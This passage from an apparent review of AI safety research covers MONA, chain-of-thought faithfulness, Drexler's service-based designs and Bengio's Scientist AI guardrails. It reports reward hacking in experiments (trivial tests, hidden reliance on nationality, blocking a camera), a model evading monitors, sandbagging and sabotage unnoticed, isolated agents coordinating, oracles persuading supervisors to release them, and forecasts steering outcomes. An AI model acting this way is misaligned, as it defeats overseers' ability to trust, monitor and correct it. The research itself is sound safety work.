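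Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI on harder problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps to train a verifier, a model that judges solutions. The team reported that, with the verifier's help, the system solved 78% of a representative set of test problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a review of such techniques, puts the improvement over outcome supervision at about 8%. Lightman and colleagues used a single fixed model to write all the solutions and did not try to improve it with reinforcement learning. Their experiment therefore shows that step labels produce a better verifier, but not what a model learns when it trains against that verifier.

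Both teams measured accuracy, but neither tested whether process supervision keeps a system's ability below some level. The process-supervised systems did about as well as the others or better.

### MONA

Step-by-step rewards don't by themselves prevent unexpected strategies. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the rewards up, so an early step can earn credit for making a later reward easier to get. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to remove that credit.

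Let sᵢ be the situation at step i, aᵢ the action that the agent takes there, and r the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[Σⱼ γʲ⁻ⁱ · r(sⱼ, aⱼ)]

where j runs over all the later steps, and γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces this with

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. Later rewards are left out, so all the foresight that training supplies comes from the overseer.

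Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Correct tests earn 0.9, whether thorough or trivial, and the program earns the fraction of tests it passes, which is 0.6 for thorough tests and 1 for trivial ones. With γ = 1, ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two rewards, so it favours trivial tests by 1.9 to 1.5. MONA counts only the 0.9 when training the test-writing step, so it favours neither. If the overseer adds 0.05 for thoroughness, MONA favours the thorough tests, while ordinary reinforcement learning still favours the trivial ones by 1.9 to 1.55.

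Farquhar and colleagues call the trivial-tests strategy multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want, and the multi-step kind needs at least two steps that work only together. They used cause-and-effect diagrams to prove what an agent has an incentive to control. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action affects its reward through that thing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has an incentive to control every later situation and reward, while in MONA this is limited to the current situation, the immediate reward and the approval. A MONA agent still has a reason to make its action look better than it is, but no reason to prepare a trick for later.

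Standard training already works much like this in the stage where people pick the better of two replies, since raters usually judge each reply separately. MONA differs more from training on long tasks in which a program checks the final result.

### Three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards.

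In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of those tests it passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests, such as a set in which every test had the same correct output. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Training with MONA led to a lower measured reward but better programs.

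The second setting was a simulated loan office. The model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The team built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, and the monitor almost never penalised it. When the team changed only the nationality in an application, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA-trained model's performance did not change, and it scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

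The third was a small grid in which an agent pushed boxes into a hole, earning 1 point per box and losing 0.01 per move. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so the agent could score twice by blocking the camera's view. With MONA it pushed in one box as intended, while agents that planned further ahead blocked the camera. The team also varied the quality of the overseer's foresight by adding noise to its approval. With more noise, the agent had to plan more steps ahead to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise there was a planning range in which it succeeded without cheating. MONA training also removed the cheating from an agent that had already learned it.

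These results support the theory in settings that the team designed to produce multi-step reward hacking. The team also tried an auction game, expecting ordinary reinforcement learning to teach two agents to collude. The agents explored collusion but did not settle on it, so the team could not use the game to test whether MONA prevents it.

### What MONA gives up and what it leaves unbounded

An agent trained with MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than one trained on the full sum of rewards. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, if not impossible, for MONA to produce AlphaGo's famous move, because no human overseer would have approved of it in advance. MONA excludes strategies that people don't understand, whether good or bad. In January 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time, in which developers could probably still detect and correct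 reward hacking.

This comes closer to a bound than the mathematics experiments do, because there is reason to expect that training won't teach plans the overseer can't appreciate, but it doesn't limit the agent to human level. Suppose the approval for each action equals the reward that a human expert could expect to earn by taking over afterwards. At each step, the agent then picks the action that would work best if the expert took over next. Farquhar and colleagues proved that this agent will earn at least as much as the expert in every situation, and they expect that MONA agents could be strongly superhuman.

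MONA also doesn't limit what the model learned in pretraining. A model might pursue a long scheme because of a character it acquired earlier, or stumble on one whose first step earned approval for other reasons. Nor can MONA prevent a trick that needs only one step. In the programming test, the model could have written a program that just listed the expected outputs. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough to evaluate and too small to do serious harm. A very capable system might need very small steps, and nobody knows how small.

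### Where the approval comes from

MONA's argument fails if the approval depends on what actually happens after the action. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast with a measurement. A frozen copy of the model finished each task, and its score became the approval for the first step. The dependence on nationality came back, because the agent could earn approval by influencing the frozen copy.

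Approval can come from a range of sources. The safest is an overseer who asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task, though this rewards only plans that the overseer could carry out. A less restrictive overseer asks whether the action looks useful if the agent continues, without watching what the agent does next. An overseer who relies on a prediction market gets better forecasts, but traders might correctly predict that cheating will produce a high score, and the overseer would then unknowingly reward the cheating. At the other end of the range, an overseer who waits for the real result has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

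Much later work on process supervision has moved towards deriving step labels from outcomes, because human labels are expensive. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several methods for doing this. One has a model continue from a step several times and uses the share of correct final answers as the step's score. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of an agent's individual actions is often unclear, so developers have to estimate it from eventual results. For mathematics, *LeanPRM* instead takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), most research on step-level reward models has stayed with formal reasoning because people can verify its steps by logic.

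A learned judge also has flaws a model can exploit. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on such a judge's scores can raise their reward without reasoning better.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, the independent researcher Heath (2026) began to test learned approval in the grid with the camera. Heath first checked the data that Google DeepMind had released for the neural-network version of the agent. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. This check confirms the published contrast, but Heath didn't rerun the original experiment for it.

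Heath then trained two models to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agents had barely learned to do anything. Their not cheating is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

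### Is the written reasoning the real reasoning?

MONA can work on actions, such as blocking a camera, which have the same effect whatever the agent was thinking. Supervising a model's written reasoning is less certain, because it restricts the model's thinking only if the model uses that text to reach its answer. Uesato and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that most of a language model's reasoning may happen inside the network rather than in what it writes.

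Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. They can't observe that process directly, so they change something and look at the effect. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) put mistakes into a model's reasoning or reworded it, and checked whether the answer changed. The models relied heavily on the text for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. Larger and more capable models were less faithful on most of the tasks. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes another test, which adds a hint towards a wrong answer. The hint often changed the answer, and the written reasoning never mentioned it.

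Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length do better on this kind of test. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that three such models reported the influence of a hint much more reliably than ordinary models, though the study used artificial tasks and tested only this aspect of faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports that reasoning models are more faithful, but not completely so. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that the written reasoning of these models is often unfaithful by default.

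The loan experiment shows one way this can happen without any pressure to hide things. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality when they meant to penalise it. The model still left nationality out of its text, even though its decisions depended on it. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training.

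Overseers may not need a model's written reasoning to be fully faithful, as long as they can notice bad behaviour by reading it, a property called monitorability. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that a model can look faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits something important. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack reported that the model's system card describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial".

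OpenAI noted that these findings come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to evade its monitors, and that it found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. It also reported that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. That is encouraging, but if the flags came partly from reading the model's reasoning, some of the drop could be because the model has become harder to monitor.

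Fortune (2026) reported that Astra also has a different architecture, looped Transformers, which pass their internal results through the same layers several times and so can do more work before writing anything. Several safety researchers told Fortune that they mainly worried about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. People can't approve or correct steps that a model never writes down. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

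## Many narrow services instead of one general agent

Overseers would depend less on reading a system's reasoning if no single system did enough to be dangerous. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed building advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which does a limited job and then stops. One service might translate documents, another might design machine parts, and others might check the designs for faults. He called the whole collection Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

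Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published the report. Drexler was responding to a common assumption in AI safety research that very advanced AI would be a single agent that keeps improving itself and pursues its own goals. He thought a collection of services could do everything useful that such an agent could. By his definition, the collection is as general as AGI and could eventually become superintelligent, so CAIS is not a plan for keeping AI weak.

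### A bounded job

Drexler's main example was translation, which shows that a system can have broad knowledge and still do a narrow job. The system takes in text, produces a translation, and stops. To translate very well, it might need to know about chemistry, history and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to choose words. Its score doesn't depend on anything that happens after it delivers the translation, so training doesn't reward long-term planning.

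He also argued that strong optimisation for a narrow job tends to remove other abilities, just as a car built for racing can't carry a busload of passengers. If developers reward good translations and penalise the use of computing power, the resulting system should be unable to plan a car's route, because that ability would use computing power without improving the translations. The argument applies only when the job is limited in time, space and scope, and the score penalises resource use and side effects. An instruction to earn as much money as possible has no such limits, and stronger optimisation would make a system following it more dangerous.

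### Services that create services

A fixed set of services would soon get a request it couldn't handle, so CAIS includes services that develop new ones. Suppose a hospital wants software that detects a rare disease in scans. One service turns the request into a specification and asks the hospital about anything unclear. Other services design, train and test a network, then monitor its results in use. The finished scan reader can't train other systems, and the services that built it have no role in treating patients.

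Drexler expected this arrangement to speed up AI research. That research consists of human tasks, so AI will take over more of it as AI becomes able to do more of what people do. By 2017 researchers were already using automated search to find better network designs and training algorithms. Better tools could help produce still better tools without any system rewriting itself. People could focus their supervision on services that act in the world, since a new training algorithm has no effect until someone applies it.

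Drexler applied the idea of narrow services to an example by Nate Soares of MIRI, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer steals resources and kidnaps people to experiment on. He replied that medical research consists of very different jobs, such as modelling cells, running experiments, comparing proposals and treating patients. Different services could do these jobs, so no single service would be told to cure cancer. People would supervise the clinical trials because the law already requires it.

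### What limits the parts and what limits the whole

The safety argument for CAIS combines several measures. Each part has a narrow job and gets limited information, computing power and time. Developers decide whether it remembers anything from one job to the next. Independent parts check its work, and people set the long-term goals, so no part needs one. Most of these measures limit the parts much more than they limit the whole collection:

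| Measure | Effect on one part | Effect on the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow training and information | It lacks skills and facts outside its job | The whole lacks them only if every part does |
| Fixed computing power and time | It can't carry out a long project | None, unless someone also caps the number of jobs |
| No memory between jobs | It can't build on its earlier work | None, if the parts save results for each other |
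| Independent checks | Other parts can reject its output | Blocks harmful actions that a checker recognises |
| No long-term goal | It has no reason to plan beyond the job | None, if the combination pursues a goal |

Limits on information carry over from the parts to the whole system better than other limits do. As Drexler pointed out, a part can't pass on information that it doesn't have. If every part lacks a fact, the system lacks it too, unless the parts can infer it. Some facts can't be inferred this way. For example, nobody could work out the text of a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics alone. But CAIS is supposed to include a service for every job, so for almost any useful skill, some part will have it.

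A time limit on each service does little to limit the whole system. A service that can run for only one minute can't complete a year-long project by itself, but a program that passes results from one job to the next can combine about 526,000 one-minute jobs into a year of work.

Dividing work among narrow services makes it easier to see what a project involves. A system that organises food production would normally call services for preparing and delivering food. If it also called a service for making nerve poisons, a monitor could raise an alarm even if no one understood how the services work internally.

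Developers might therefore be able to state a capability bound for a single service, at least if they trained it on narrow data. CAIS has no such bound for the collection of services, and Drexler did not claim one. He wanted to make a very capable system safer by ensuring that no part of it combined broad power with a long-term goal.

### Language models and the open agency

In 2023 Drexler reassessed the report in light of language models. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single model could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He thought the report's general picture still fitted well, because developers were using fine-tuning and prompts to adapt these models to particular jobs. But he accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. Language models also weakened his argument that combining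 many abilities in one system would be much more complicated than building separate services.

They also weaken the argument about racing cars and buses, which depends on unneeded abilities taking up a lot of resources. The 2019 report already contained evidence that they might not. Google had trained one network to translate 12 language pairs. The network had 278 million parameters, no more than a network for a single pair, and translated nearly as well as the best single-pair networks. If extra abilities take up so few resources, pressure for efficiency may not remove them.

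Drexler's later proposal doesn't need the parts to be narrow. In what he called the open agency model, Drexler assigned planning, criticism and action to separate components under human direction. If a city wanted to build a water treatment plant, the work could go like this:

1. Officials write down the goal and the budget and give them to several models, which propose different plans.
2. Other models compare the plans and look for mistakes, hidden costs and risks.
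3. The officials choose a plan and discard the rest.
4. Separate agents carry out pieces of the plan, each with its own schedule and budget.
5. Independent monitors report on the results, and the officials revise the plan.

A plan has to exist outside the model that produced it, because other components have to carry it out. Critics can reject any poorly explained plan. The goal is part of the prompt, so it is easy to change, whereas an agent with a goal of its own might resist the change.

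Drexler warned that in this model, "division of labor does not imply division of competence". An arbitrarily capable AI system could fill any of the roles. The open agency model therefore limits what each component is permitted to do, but not what it could do in a different role. The 2019 design offered some hope of bounding the components' capabilities, which this version gives up in order to work with the general models that developers actually build.

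### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a small model can achieve when millions of separate calls each do part of a job. The task was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

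Earlier experiments had found that the best language models reliably solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more. Even a small error rate per move is enough to cause this. A model that gets 99% of moves right has about a one-in-23,000 chance of making 1,000 correct moves in a row.

Meyerson and colleagues called the model separately for each move. Each call included a written strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, but not a long record of earlier moves. The model returned the next move and the resulting positions, which a program passed to the next call.

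The program also requested each move several times and accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of every other answer. Suppose that the model gives the right answer with probability p and that, in the worst case, all its wrong answers are the same. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. Swapping every vote produces a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as probable as the swapped version. That ratio is the same for every such pair, so the chance of accepting the right move is

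1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With 99% accuracy per vote, the formula gives these results:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | about 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes a wrong move about 99 times less likely and adds only about one call per move. Voting needs so few extra calls only because the steps are so small. Votes count together only if the answers match exactly, and long answers rarely do. By the team's cost formula, asking each call for 1,000 moves instead of one would make the job more than 10,000 times as expensive at the same accuracy.

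For the run, the team used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Its error rate on short answers was around one in 1,000, so a lead of three votes was enough. The program threw away answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because long answers were more likely to be wrong. Beyond about 700 tokens, roughly one answer in ten was wrong. The system completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

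An ordinary program can also solve this puzzle. Because the team supplied the strategy, the experiment tested whether models can carry out a long plan, not whether they can come up with one. In a preliminary extension, the team used some model calls to propose ways of splitting up a problem and others to vote on the proposals. It reports promising results on multiplying large numbers.

Meyerson and colleagues think this approach could make AI safer. A call that chooses one move needs very little information about the world, and people can audit it easily. Small models can do most of the work, which avoids some risks of larger ones. These advantages help people control the parts, but testing a single model on the whole puzzle would have underestimated the system, because the result would have suggested failure within a few hundred moves. The team believes today's models already have nearly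 all the raw intelligence needed to build superintelligent systems from them.

Much less accurate models could also be enough. If a model got each move right only 60% of the time and its errors were independent, requiring a lead of 46 votes would reduce wrong moves to fewer than one in 100 million. This would take about 230 votes per move, which is possible but requires a lot of compute.

The method stops working when a particular wrong answer is more common than the right one, because extra votes then make the wrong answer more likely to win. The whole system can therefore do only tasks that someone can divide into steps its parts usually get right. Nobody knows which important tasks this limit excludes. Christiano's HCH, the imaginary hierarchy of people who consult copies of themselves, has the same problem.

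### When a planning service amounts to an agent

Each of the Towers of Hanoi calls had too small a job to influence the strategy. A service that plans a company's next ten years has a limited job only in the sense that it stops when it delivers the plan. To make a good plan, it has to predict competitors' actions, changes in the law and people's reactions, and the company may do whatever the plan recommends.

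Drexler argued in 2019 that people would keep the important decisions. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and people usually have time to choose among them. He expected AI to take direct control where a delay would be harmful, as in missile defence or high-speed trading. Strategy is made more slowly, and the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades even though it provides for immediate retaliation. In an emergency, a leader could still pick quickly from a list of good options.

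This is convincing as long as the list of plans is good. The person choosing may not notice that the best option is missing, and a planner that always presents one attractive plan alongside two bad ones has in effect made the decision. Several independent planners and critics would help if they don't all leave out the same things.

Components that are not agents can also form an agent when combined. *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* lists four features that agents generally have: goals, the ability to act, an understanding of their situation and the ability to plan. For example, a person making tea wants a cup of tea, has hands, knows where the kettle is and can work out what to do. Different components can each supply some of these features without being agents themselves. In an open agency, people supply the goals and other components supply the rest, so the combined system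 has all four features.

Much of the open agency's safety depends on the people in it, who can change the goal or stop the work between steps. If a company replaced them with a standing instruction to increase profits and sent the winning plan directly to the components that act, it would turn the same components into an agent without making any of them more capable.

This could also happen without anyone intending it. For example, one service might give more computing power to whichever services attract the most users, while another keeps adjusting those services to make them more popular. Together they may pursue users and computing power indefinitely, though nobody gave either of them that goal. Drexler recognised that there is no sharp line between agents and other systems, and that connected services might develop agent-like behaviour. He called for more research on how to prevent such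 behaviour.

### Building agents out of services

Some users will want an agent and build one on purpose. Drexler conceded that a comprehensive collection of services would include some for building dangerous agents. He also conceded that people wanted to create AGI so strongly that someone would probably succeed unless others actively prevented it. The AutoGPT scaffold later turned GPT-4 into a simple agent.

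He thought the danger would be smaller if superintelligent services existed before superintelligent agents, because defenders could use the services for advice, surveillance and security. A new agent would then face opponents with similar abilities and far more resources.

This reply depends on the services arriving first and on people using them well. After language models arrived, Drexler thought general agents might be easier to build than he had expected, which makes the first condition less certain. When he presented the open agency model, he also wrote that preventing catastrophe might take a degree of human coordination that is difficult to achieve. Even a successful defence would limit only what a dangerous agent can do, not what users can build from the services, and companies may have commercial reasons to sell users complete agents.

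### Copies that fail or cooperate together

Checks by independent parts are powerful because their chances of missing a problem multiply. If five reviewers each miss 20% of bad plans and their mistakes are unrelated, only about one bad plan in 3,000 gets past all five. If the reviewers are copies with exactly the same blind spots, 20% of bad plans still get through.

The million-step experiment showed both patterns. In a test on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, two runs of GPT-4.1 mini never made a mistake on the same move. But in the full puzzle, when the team also counted long and badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong much more often than if errors were independent. Discarding those answers reduced these shared errors, but a few moves still had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

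A single move in the puzzle can ruin the whole job if the model usually gives the same wrong answer there. If it gives that answer 60% of the time, a vote that requires a lead of four accepts it 84% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues suggest varying the wording of the prompts, and they expect more general systems to need different models for different roles.

The AI systems might also cooperate to deceive their users. Drexler thought this would be easiest for a few similar systems that interact repeatedly and can see what the others do. He thought it would be hard for a large, varied group in which each system does one job, remembers nothing and knows little about the others, especially if any one of them could expose the deception. He expected developers to prefer the varied group anyway, because a range of proposals and critics produces better answers.

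Copies of one model lack that variety at first. Drexler pointed out in 2023 that developers can make copies differ through fine-tuning and prompts, and can choose whether to give them memory or let them communicate. But a safety argument that relies on separate agents needs evidence that they are separate in practice. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated and coordinated during a cybersecurity evaluation in July.

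### One model in many roles

Current products with several agents can resemble CAIS even when the same general model fills every role. A programming product might have a planner, a coder and a reviewer, each with its own instructions and tools, but the division between them may exist only in the software. Voyager's three roles all used GPT-4, and every vote in the million-step puzzle came from GPT-4.1 mini.

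The division is still useful. If the reviewer has no internet access, it can't send data to a stranger, and if the coder can't approve its own work, some mistakes will be easier to catch. But these are limits on permission, which someone can remove by changing the settings. The reviewer's instructions limit what it tends to do, and a cleverly worded document might cause it to do something else.

A developer can test whether a service has narrow abilities or only a narrow role by giving it a different job. A network trained only on pairs of translated sentences would be useless at reviewing code, but a general language model instructed to act as a translator would probably do it quite well.

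## Predictors without goals: Scientist AI

Drexler tried to keep long-term goals out of AI by giving each service a short, narrow job. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and Turing Award winner, wants to build a single system with very broad knowledge and no goals at all. He calls it Scientist AI because it would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop the idea. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported funding of $30 million, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported $40 million.

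Scientist AI limits a system's goals but does not bound its capability, and Bengio did not intend it to. One of its main uses would be to check the plans of AI agents, and TRT World reported that Bengio thinks such a monitor has to be at least as intelligent as the agent it checks.

### Oracles in boxes

Researchers have long used the term "oracle" for an AI that only answers questions. Early proposals mostly assumed that the oracle would be a powerful agent and looked for ways to confine it. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that even perfect confinement has to let the answers out, and that a clever oracle could use them to persuade its supervisors to release it. In informal experiments with people playing both roles, the oracle succeeded surprisingly often.

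One remedy is a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers that people believe to be safe. If engineers ask which of eight bridge designs is strongest, it can reply with a number but can't write persuasive text. The drawback is that it can't suggest a ninth design. Bengio hopes to avoid this restriction by training a system that never develops the goal of escaping.

### Averaging over theories

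*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the observed data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Since more than one theory usually fits the data, the inference machine averages the theories' predictions, giving more weight to the more plausible theories.

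The 2025 proposal contains no equations, but Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, had already written the calculation down. Let D be the data and τ a theory. The weight of τ is proportional to its starting weight P(τ) multiplied by the probability that it gave to the data. The averaged prediction of an answer y to a question x is then

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(τ | D) · P(y | x, τ, D)

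where the sum runs over all the theories.

Suppose an AI agent at a chemical company proposes a reaction with a new solvent. Under one theory, the mixture overheats once in 1,000 runs, and under another, once in five. The company starts by giving the theories equal weight, and its chemists carry out ten supervised runs without any overheating. This result had a probability of 99% under the first theory and 11% under the second, so their weights are now about 0.9 and 0.1. The averaged risk for the next run is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209, or about 2%.

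In a realistic system nobody could list all the theories, so a neural network would have to learn to approximate the average. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that this makes Scientist AI safer as it gets more computing power. Its training objective has a single best solution, the correct average, and more computation brings the network closer to it. They contrasted this with evidence that current models become more prone to deception as developers train them with more compute. Conjecture, by contrast, expected the safety case for its own design to fail if someone made the system more intelligent.

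The safety argument covers harm from the system's own errors or hidden aims, but not deliberate misuse, because a more accurate answer is no safer in the hands of someone who wants to do damage. Bengio and colleagues also envision a highly capable system that would help human scientists, check other AI systems, and help researchers build superintelligent AI more safely.

### A guardrail that assumes the worst plausible theory

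A guardrail is a separate component that estimates the risk of harm from a proposed action and blocks the action if that risk is above a threshold. If the chemical company sets the threshold at 5%, a guardrail that uses the averaged risk will allow the reaction, even though the real risk is 20% if the second theory is true.

Bengio and colleagues illustrated the problem in 2024 with a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. The others may outvote that person. The committee must adopt the highest estimate any member gives to be sure it doesn't underestimate the risk. But applying this rule to every conceivable theory would block almost everything, so the guardrail should consider only plausible theories.

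Their simplest rule multiplies each theory's weight by the risk it predicts, and uses the risk from the theory with the largest product. Here the products are 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the guardrail uses the second theory's risk, 0.2.

| Rule | Estimated risk | Decision with a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.1% | allow |
| Cautious | 20% | block |

More evidence can change the cautious decision. If the supervised runs continue without overheating, the second theory loses weight. After 24 runs in total, the rule switches to the first theory and allows the reaction. The averaging rule would have allowed it after six runs. If the second theory were true, the chance of 24 safe runs in a row would be about one in 200.

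When the observations are independent and all come from the same source, Bengio and colleagues proved that this cautious estimate eventually stops falling below the true risk. The proof doesn't establish how much data that takes. They also gave a second rule for data that depend on earlier events, as when an agent's actions determine what it observes. Under this rule, the guardrail ranks the theories from heaviest to lightest and keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. It then uses the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts. In the example, the guardrail keeps the second theory if α is 0.1 or less.

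Let p be the starting weight of the true theory. If α is less than δ · p, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate never falls below the true risk, however long the system runs. With p = 0.5 and α just under 0.01, that probability is at least 98%. With a million equally weighted theories, α would have to be below 0.00000002 for the same assurance. The guardrail would then consider some very far-fetched theories when estimating risk, and might block nearly everything useful.

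The second rule can also guard against sensor tampering. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when a sensor records harm. As long as the sensor works, no data can distinguish them. With a low enough α, the guardrail keeps both, so it can block the first attempt to disable the sensor, provided the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harm. Cohen and colleagues take a similar approach with a cautious imitator that uses the lowest probability any plausible hypothesis assigns to an action.

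### The exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a simple simulation. In each game, a program chose among ten slot machines for up to 25 turns. The payouts depended on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, so there were 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at the start. If a payout exceeded a set level, the machine exploded and the game ended. The program preferred machines with high expected payouts, which were also more likely to explode.

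The team compared the guardrails over 10,000 games. Averaging prevented all explosions when the threshold was strict, but with a looser threshold the program often blew up and generally earned less than it would have with a guardrail that knew the true theory. The second cautious rule's results depended heavily on α. Values near zero prevented most explosions by blocking almost every action, while values near 1 blocked very little. At values in between, the rule performed about as well as averaging, sometimes with fewer explosions and sometimes more.

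This is a modest result for the cautious approach. Because the true theory started with a weight of 1/1,024, the guarantee applies only when α is below about 0.001, where the guardrail is extremely conservative. For larger values of α, the rule usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The simulation also did not use a trained predictor, because with so few theories a computer can calculate the weights exactly.

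Even the guardrail that was given the truth failed when the threshold was too loose, because small risks add up over many choices, as they do for a quantilizer. Over 25 actions, a 10% chance of an explosion per action becomes a 93% chance of at least one.

### How LawZero would train the predictor

A correct average over theories has no aims, but a neural network trained to approximate it might still acquire some. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents LawZero's case that this is unlikely. The paper attributes what it calls implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified, to the standard training recipe. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate people, possibly including drives such as self-preservation, and reinforcement learning from human feedback then rewards answers for their effect on the people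 who judge them. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* similarly attributes flattery in current models to training them to please.

The proposed procedure would replace both stages:

1. Software rewrites the training text as statements that are either true or false. Most become records that somebody said something, with the source and date. Only direct measurements, proven statements and the outputs of programs count as facts.
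2. A network called the Predictor learns to give the probability of any statement in any context. Developers train it from scratch on the rewritten data, without starting from an existing language model.
3. A second model, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might account for the data. The Predictor estimates their probabilities and can average over them to improve its answers.
4. Ordinary software passes questions to the Predictor, and a guardrail withholds any answer whose release would raise the risk of harm too much.

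For example, the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The training data would record that the society stated this in 2025. The Explainer must include "the claim is true" among the possible explanations for any statement, so the Predictor also has to estimate the probability that the Earth really is accelerating upwards. This probability should be very low, because the claim conflicts with most of the other data.

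A language model trained on a swindler's letters learns to write like a swindler. The Predictor should instead learn that a swindler wrote the letters because he wanted money. When asked whether an investment is sound, it would then estimate whether that is true, rather than predict what a swindler would say.

The most important rule is that training may never reward a Predictor for what happens as a result of its answers, and developers may not choose between saved versions on that basis either. They can include later events in the data for a new Predictor, but only as facts to explain. The rule may be hard to follow in practice. A company that dropped one version because customers disliked its answers would be choosing between versions based on the effects of their answers, even if its training code followed the rule.

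### Accurate forecasts that steer

Accuracy alone would not rule out hidden goals, as an example in the 2026 paper illustrates. A marker regularly moves one step left or right along a number line. Before each step, the system publishes the probability that the marker will move right, and publishing any figure from 25% to 75% makes that figure the true probability. A system with the hidden goal of keeping the marker near +5 could publish 75% when the marker was to the left of +5 and 25% when it was to the right. Every forecast would be correct, and the marker would drift to +5 and stay near it.

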